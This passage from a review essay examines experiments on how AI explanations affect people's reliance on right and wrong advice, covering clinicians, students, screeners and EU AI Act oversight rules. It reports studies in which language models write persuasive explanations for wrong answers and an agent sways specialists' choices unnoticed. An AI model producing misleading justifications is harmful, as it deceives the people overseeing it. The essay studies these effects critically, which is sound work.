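To make trust appropriate, an explanation also has to be worse when the AI's answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with clinicians reading chest X-rays, using explanations in text, pictures or both. The amount of correct information in the explanations varied independently of whether the AI's advice was right. Clinicians performed better when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. Poor explanations of right advice made their performance worse, and good explanations of wrong advice misled them into agreeing. If designers make every explanation more accurate and polished but don't make the AI more accurate, its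 errors could therefore become harder to catch.

But people do not always correct for a defect that an explanation reveals. In the study of 457 clinicians mentioned earlier, explanations showed that a biased AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 when the question was why they could not breathe. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, so the explanations recovered at most about two points. The clinicians may not have noticed what information the AI was using, or may not have understood that it mattered.

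Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the factors that make reliance less appropriate, since people rely more on advice when they cannot do the task themselves. But a good explanation can also help more when the task is hard. People don't need a highlighted path through a maze they can solve at a glance, and in the brain-scan trial, the gains were largest on complex bleeds. Explanations seem to help more on hard tasks only when checking the answer is much easier than finding it. If both are hard, as they are for a lay person judging a mole, people have little choice but to guess or follow the AI.

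Higher stakes give people a reason to check advice, as the payments in the maze experiments did, but they do little for people who can't check it because the explanation contains nothing that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. The medical students earned more for accurate answers and knew that patients would benefit from them, but explanations still drew them towards wrong advice.

Experts should be able to check advice that people without their expertise cannot. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the most likely diagnosis for photographs of skin disease. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. In MIT's account of the research, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

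The physicians' scores do not justify much confidence in that interpretation. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy would have barely fallen even if they had followed every wrong suggestion. To test expertise on the same task, Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. But this label covers both people who copy the AI and people who ignore it and cannot diagnose the disease. At 11.5% accuracy, about three physicians in four would fail both of two difficult cases without any influence from the AI.

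Other evidence suggests that knowledge protects people only partly. The biased AI misled practising clinicians. Among the medical students in Wuhan, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Weak but overconfident students gained 9.9 points overall. Capable students had more right answers to lose, and their doubts made them easier to persuade. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the negative influences on appropriate reliance, but they cite only one study, in which people identified birds.

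Expertise probably helps when the explanation refers to something the expert can check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and knows how often harmless moles have one. A lay participant can look too, but may not know how irregular a border has to be to count, so almost any mole could seem to fit the description.

### From lay participants to professionals

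Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the papers acknowledged this kind of limitation. The experiments were fairly large, averaging about 309 participants, but adding more crowd workers would not make the results more representative of loan officers or radiologists.

Explanations do seem to make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, across different groups and tasks. They had this effect on crowd workers assessing reviews, lay people judging moles and medical students choosing medicines. These groups differ widely in training, and the medical students were answering the kind of question they had studied for. Qualified doctors are probably affected to some degree too, especially given how the biased AI influenced them.

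The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A professional usually has a first opinion, other sources of information and some experience of how cases turn out. Xu and colleagues' participants had only a photograph, whereas a doctor can examine the patient and ask how long the mole has been there. A professional could therefore depend less on an explanation. But a professional who sees hundreds of explanations a week may also stop reading them, and few of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

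The balance between overreliance and underreliance may also differ between clinicians and lay people. Experiments with lay people have concentrated on overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis complain that underreliance gets too little attention. The clinicians reading brain scans lost more from rejecting right advice than from accepting wrong advice. An explanation that increased reliance on all advice, right or wrong, might therefore do them more good than harm, but it could be dangerous for a patient deciding from a photograph whether to see a doctor.

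A hospital choosing a decision aid would therefore do better to test it on its own staff than to rely on an average from lay participants. The test needs to include enough wrong advice to measure overreliance, and to compare the AI with explanations to the same AI without them. It also needs to measure each person's results, since the sonographers' average alone would not have shown that some of them did worse.

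## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A heat map comes from a calculation on the model that made the prediction, whereas a language model's explanation is more text, which the model can write after the answer is fixed. The explanation can read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. If the loan system had predicted repayment, the same language model could have written, "The applicant's good salary covers the debt comfortably, and a single missed payment is common."

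In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked language models to explain incorrect answers, and the explanations made those answers look right to both people and other models used as judges. The models often reframed the question or picked out details that favoured the wrong answer. The human raters often disagreed with one another, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

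*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found various answers to everyday common-sense questions. Although the questions required no expertise, reading a model's arguments for an answer, against it or both shifted people's ratings.

Explanations may also affect what people believe about a model's accuracy. Palod and colleagues report that in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), users overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations, so their trust was poorly calibrated.

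### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues designed an experiment in which people had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgment.

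Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 had generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups after R1 had answered.

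The main measure was false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Despite its name, false trust is based on people's judgments of particular answers, not on how much they said they trusted the AI. It also doesn't directly give the share of wrong answers they accepted. People who saw only the answer judged 57.3% of answers correct, and 47.3% of those were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, they accepted 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5 = 54.2% of the wrong ones.

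| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

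(The accuracy figures seem to come from a slightly different count, so some differ a little from what the first two columns imply.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. This contradicts their table, where false trust was highest with the answer alone.

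People who saw a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more of the wrong ones, so the figures don't support the idea that traces merely persuade. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either a trace or arguments on both sides. One-sided explanations fit that idea better, since they made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, but even with them the gap was 16 points.

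People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful traces. This suggests that an unhelpful trace was a slight sign of a wrong answer, but people reacted to it more strongly than the difference in error rates justified.

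People's ratings were a poor guide to where an explanation came from. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But the trace was at least text that R1 had produced on the way to its answer, while the one-sided explanation came from a model that had played no part in producing that answer.

With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, a difference between two conditions would have to be roughly 14 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Showing arguments on both sides reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points. People accepted more right answers when they saw a trace, and that difference just passes the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because each person made several judgments. The experiment is a reason to test two-sided explanations further,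 but it doesn't establish that they work better than traces.

Two-sided explanations may also make people less accurate when they think they already know the answer. In those cases, accuracy was 61.5% with arguments on both sides and 80.0% without any explanation. On problems that people thought they might solve with more time, it was 64.0% with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but a well-written objection could plausibly make someone doubt an answer they had correctly recognised.

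The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides, because accepting right answers would matter more. False trust would fall below 10% in every condition, even though people would be no better at spotting errors. This makes it risky to compare false trust between older models and the more capable ones now in use.

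### More persuasion without better decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. Of the 320 participants, some predicted from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a course, and others predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

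The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the conditions. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanation, so an explanation evidently does not need a persuasive tone to make people follow the AI more often. The extreme version did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing.

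Extra reliance on GPT-4o produced no apparent gain in accuracy, although its predictions were right about 70% of the time. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that no gain appeared because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. A gain of a point or two could also have gone undetected.

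The explanations probably could not have helped much. They covered facts participants could already see in the table, such as study time and absences, and gave participants no way to check whether the student had passed. The feature weights for the loan applicant had the same problem.

### Screening ideas for a prize

Field evidence comes from MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures through annual challenges. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 people screen 48 entries to its 2024 challenge on global health equity. The screeners were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community volunteers. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale. They made 3,002 decisions in total.

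*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper, reports that screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as the volunteers.

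The versions differ on whether the AI improved decisions. The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, and that adding rationales brought no further improvement. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the journalist Heather Wright (2026) quotes a later version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, although screeners followed the latter more. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the later result the same way.

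The safest conclusion, which both versions support, is that adding a rationale did not improve decisions. The later version also suggests that rationales can cancel the benefit of a good recommendation, but showing this requires a direct comparison of recommendations with and without rationales. Even if recommendations without rationales clearly beat unaided screening and those with rationales do not, the difference between the two may be small enough to be due to chance.

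According to Wright, rationales also seem to have increased compliance mainly with recommendations to reject, leading screeners to turn down more entries that an expert panel would have let through. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a consultancy's summary, screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they could not see its recommendation, so most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself.

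A wrong rejection matters more than a wrong acceptance at this stage because nobody looks at a rejected entry again, while later judges can still eliminate a weak one. But "wrong" here means the screener disagreed with the panel. Nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded, and experts can also misjudge unusual ideas.

*Innovating with Generative AI* recommends leaving out rationales when people screen ideas. That is a reasonable default for this task, but the experiment tested only rationales that argued for the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues found that screeners who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule them, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. Perhaps reading closely helped the screeners find mistakes, but they may equally have clicked more because they already disagreed and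 wanted to justify their disagreement.

### Arguments where either choice is defensible

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied decisions that have no right answer. They gave 50 specialists in causal inference a data set to analyse with an AI coding agent. The specialists had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to continue a policy. For each choice, a coin flip that the specialists did not know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

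On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Either option was defensible, and accepting a good argument for one of them is reasonable, so this was not overreliance in the usual sense. It is still worrying that the coin flip, not any difference in the evidence, decided most of the choices. A specialist who had heard only the case for one option could sincerely give reasons for it, and a manager reading those reasons would have no sign that the agent had supplied them.

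The experiment does not show how much the arguments contributed, since the specialists might have followed the agent's suggestion even without them, to save effort. Measuring the arguments' effect would require a comparison group whose agent stated its preference without defending it. Arguments on both sides seem particularly suitable for decisions like these, where the aim is to make people aware of a choice they might overlook.

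### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. Its first experiment used visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. Twenty-seven students answered a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer at each step.

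Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation or heat map left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The researchers called this slight rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy the persuasion paradox.

Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. One used similar puzzles and the other used logic questions from the law school admission test. In both, the researchers chose ten hard questions of which the AI had answered six correctly and four incorrectly.

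| What students saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer alone | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and stated probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

The most striking results in the first version were for recovery, which means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the right one. On the visual puzzles, students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors with a language model's explanation and from 37.5% with stated probabilities. Twenty students saw four wrong answers each, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80.

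The first version gave a p-value below .001 for the differences in recovery, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in a thousand experiments. But it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The revised analysis gives p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05 for statistical significance. The revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, concludes that no form of support was consistently best. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), dates the revision to 18 August.

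The test of whether any of the four forms of support differed gave p = .055. That is too weak to support the first version's claim that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover. It also doesn't show that explanations and probabilities work equally well, because a test with groups this small could easily miss a real difference. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, which may partly account for any difference between them.

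Stated probabilities had another advantage on the puzzles because they covered every possible answer, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could see its second. An explanation of the first choice might raise doubts about it, but did not help the student find another answer.

On the logic questions, students were most accurate, by a wide margin, when they saw the language model's explanations. Their accuracy was 72.5%, well above the 60% the AI achieved alone. With these explanations, they also accepted the most right answers (89.2%) and recovered from the most errors (47.5%, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer). The evidence for recovery is weaker than the evidence for accuracy, because the paper again prints one test statistic for both.

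Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions. A student can check a step in the explanation against the passage, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. The probabilities were also worse on the logic questions, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

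The gain on logic questions conflicts with the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations did not help people with questions from the same test. Newer models may write more useful explanations, these ten questions may have happened to suit them, or the 20 students in that group may have been unusually able. A larger experiment should test the result before anyone builds on it.

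The first version also stated that ratings such as trust predicted performance poorly, but its own averages do not fit this well. Students gave the highest trust ratings to stated probabilities on the puzzles (4.54 out of 5) and to the language model's explanations on the logic questions (4.45). These forms of support also produced the highest accuracy. However, the differences in trust on the puzzles were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that trust ratings predict performance well.

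### Sources, contradictions and clues

If explanations help when people can check them, one remedy is to give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

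A source lets the reader look outside the model's own text, but a reader can spot an inconsistency from the text alone. If an explanation gives the applicant's debt as 40% of a year's income in one line and 25% in the next, the officer knows that something is wrong without looking anything up. A system that edits out such contradictions to make its text read better may remove a useful warning.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI systems. A team agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but 45% of the time when the systems disagreed and one was right. Teams rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but they did so in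 more than 10% of cases when both systems agreed on the wrong answer.

Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching, meaning switches from a wrong answer to a right one. In one round, one system agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while the other proposed a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to its answer, which was right.

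Gor and colleagues also examined which features of explanations were associated with right answers and which with players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players were drawn more to surface features, such as quotation marks and wording that resembled the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked near the top for both. A system could therefore persuade people by quoting the question without using the quotation to support its answer.

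The researchers write that citing clues helped players give up wrong answers, but they did not assign explanations at random and acknowledge that the study cannot establish causes. A system may cite clues more often when a question is easy, and its answer is then more likely to be right anyway. Explanations also seem to have had little influence overall. A researcher who watched the recordings attributed only 4.4% of teams' revised answers to explanations, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the systems and 35.0% to the players' own knowledge. The count depends on what players said aloud, so it may miss explanations that influenced players but went unmentioned.

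Stated confidence was less useful than it had been on the visual puzzles. When teams relied on it, they were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because 90% confidence from one system did not mean the same as 90% from another. But the teams learned from experience. When the two systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The players repeatedly saw which system had been right, which people who judge eight exam answers or screen a few dozen proposals rarely do.

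## Explanations and the human in the loop

Many AI policies depend on a human in the loop, a person who reviews a system's outputs and can change or stop them before they take effect. These policies assume that people can oversee an AI system if it is transparent enough for them to understand. The European Union's AI Act comes close to stating this assumption in its preamble. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for transparency because some AI systems are opaque and complex, and for designs that let the organisations using them understand how they work.

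### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, so the loan officer's system would probably be one. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could change that.

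The article does not clearly require an explanation of every output. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". The information about groups could well help the loan officer more, since it could show that the system performs poorly for farmers.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to enable overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output, and disregard it or stop the system. Overseers should also "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Psychologists use the term both for following wrong advice and for missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, which is the error the officers of the Royal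 Majesty made.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 applies yet as of December 2026, because an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, such as medical devices. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

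Two related duties do apply, one on AI literacy and one on transparency. The AI literacy rules date from February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI after the amendment, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The European Commission also lists transparency duties under Article 50 that took effect on 2 August 2026. These are mainly about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with content it produced, which gives an overseer little help in judging an output.

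Regulators may find the postponed rules hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer has recognised automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of the bias and doing too little about its causes in a system's design and setting.

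Awareness may not be enough. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice would mislead doctors who had studied how AI works. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, wrong suggestions from ChatGPT swayed the 44 physicians despite their 20 hours of training. Because all of them had the training, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the bias.

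### What an overseer has to do

To stop a harmful output, an overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and have the time and authority to act.

An explanation can help the overseer most in judging an output, if it contains something they can check, like the highlighted path through the maze. It can also help them notice errors, if wrong outputs come with visibly odd explanations and the overseer is still reading them. It gives the overseer no more authority, takes up time, and cannot change what their employer rewards. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to approve the system's predictions quickly, however well the system explains them.

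Article 14 calls for overseers to notice both individual wrong outputs and deterioration in the system as a whole, but an explanation usually concerns a single output. An officer could find every explanation plausible and never realise that the system now gets twice as many applicants wrong as it did last year.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system that gave no reasons for its verdicts. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but they had set its answers to be correct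 on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since all of the AI's verdicts in the last block were wrong, the participants must have overridden 58% of them and accepted the other 42%. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors. But they would have done better still without it. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the verdict, and these unaided answers did not become less accurate.

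Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) did. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5. Participants were therefore still neutral, on average, about a system that was wrong every time, which in Lee and See's terms is trust with very poor resolution.

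The decline was harder to notice than it sounds. Participants do not seem to have received feedback on the answers, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and makes mistakes independently of the AI's. The doctor would disagree with the AI on 30% of the recordings in the first block, 45% in the second and 50% in the third. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from three to five, which the doctor could easily attribute to harder cases.

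In the last block, the same doctor would disagree with the AI 75% of the time. The researchers had also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as another sign that something was broken. Most participants still did not report a problem. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though these were no less accurate, so some may have blamed themselves.

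An organisation that later learns the right diagnoses has a much easier task. A system that is right 90% of the time has only about a 1.3% chance of making four or more errors in ten cases, so the second block alone would have been a strong warning. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers monitor reliability across many cases, rather than leaving it to doctors treating patients under time pressure.

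Giving individual doctors feedback may not solve the problem. Digital Health Insights describes two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified invented patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors learned whether patients recovered, which contradicted the classification, but did not notice the errors. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

The heart-sound experiment compressed a decline into 40 recordings, and a system is unlikely in practice to get a yes-or-no question wrong every time. Real malfunctions may be subtler and so harder to notice, but doctors would also have the patient in front of them. The experiment did not test explanations, though Schlicker and colleagues suggest them, along with indicators of uncertainty, as possible warning signs. The earlier study of 457 clinicians gives some reason to doubt that explanations would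 help, since they did little to protect the clinicians from a biased system.

### Right judgments overturned by wrong advice

Overseers can also fail when they already have the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and saw the same images with an AI system's estimates two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right when working alone was wrong after seeing wrong advice.

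The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start, so it does not mean that experts resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. The RSR measure includes only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong, and dividing the 38 by that smaller number would give a higher rate of overreliance.

Another 29 estimates went from wrong to right, fewer than the 38 that went from right to wrong. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with AI than without it. This is possible because an estimate that moves from 26% to 24% may cross the threshold with hardly any change in its error. Some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway, since experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages. No comparison group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many.

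The experts assessed half of the images under time pressure. Time pressure did not make overturned judgments more frequent, but when they occurred, the estimates were further from the truth. Experts also relied more on the AI's estimate when they had less time. Those with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

Experience seems to protect only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. These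 drops look much larger than the pathologists' 7% partly because they concern only wrong suggestions. They also overstate the harm compared with working alone, since the higher figures include the benefit of a right suggestion.

### Making people think first

One remedy for accepting advice without thinking is to make people think about it, which designers call cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

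In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. In the ordinary versions, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
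| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, and its three versions did about equally well. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than without any AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the percentages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. But it also improved their judgment, because their accuracy rose much more when the AI was wrong than it fell when the AI was right.

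Buçinca and colleagues also report that people dislike the designs that protect them most. Their evidence is mainly correlations across people, which show that those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Only the ratings of complexity differed clearly between the two kinds of design. The researchers also found that, for the complete decision, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others, but both groups gained by similar amounts in picking the ingredient to remove.

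The same idea did not help the physicians. Those who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's classification did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they did worse, at 52% against 65%, but with 24 people in each group a gap that large could be due to chance. Spillner and colleagues also found that answering first did not reduce overreliance.

The difference may depend on whether people could find the AI's errors once they stopped to think. In the meal experiment, the AI erred by failing to recognise the food highest in carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a person who looked carefully could see a bowl of rice in the picture and no rice on the list. The physicians had only the AI's verdict to compare with what they heard themselves. Asking them to answer first made them form their own opinion, but they still had no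 way to check the AI's.

People's confidence in their own answers may also affect whether they rely on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the revised paper on visual puzzles and logic questions, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer. If someone at one confidence level had a 50% chance of switching, someone one point higher would have about a 37% chance. If this relationship holds for doctors, those who were losing confidence during the heart-sound experiment would have become easier to sway just as the AI's advice was getting worse.

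Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion still helps in some settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in Xu and colleagues' skin disease experiments, both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanations first. A hospital that uses such explanations therefore has some reason to ask for the doctor's opinion first, but it should not count on this to reveal that a system is failing.

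### Stating how confident the system is

An overseer can use an AI system's stated confidence to see which outputs deserve attention, but it gives no reason for any of them. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI system was right 75% of the time. Half of the workers were also shown, with each piece of advice, an accurate figure for how many times out of ten the system was right about similar people.

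Workers who saw the confidence figures switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. Without the figures, workers switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The researchers call this better trust calibration, but they measured switching, which is evidence about reliance. A follow-up with feature-importance explanations found no such effect, but only nine people saw the explanations, far too few to rule one out.

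Better-matched reliance did not improve decisions. The researchers attribute this to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. Suppose that, in the system's least certain cases, the system is right 55% of the time and the loan officer 50%. The officer has good reason to doubt the system, but replacing its answers with their own would make the results slightly worse. When the system is very confident, the officer has usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changes few decisions.

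If this is correct, stated confidence should help people who know something the AI does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by hiding each person's marital status from one version of the system and telling workers they had this extra information. Having it made no difference to the effect of stated confidence. But the version without marital status was 83% accurate on ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the full version, so workers had gained hardly any useful knowledge.

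Later results are mixed. Buçinca and colleagues included a version that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and it did no better than an explanation alone. The review by Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance. Stated probabilities did best in the visual puzzles but not in the logic questions. The usefulness of confidence figures depends on their accuracy, which overseers usually have no quick way to check.

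This weakness matters most when a system breaks. A system that receives unfamiliar or corrupted data may keep reporting high confidence, because it computes its confidence from the same data. Even an accurate warning helps only if someone reads it, and nobody read the one on the Royal Majesty's GPS display.

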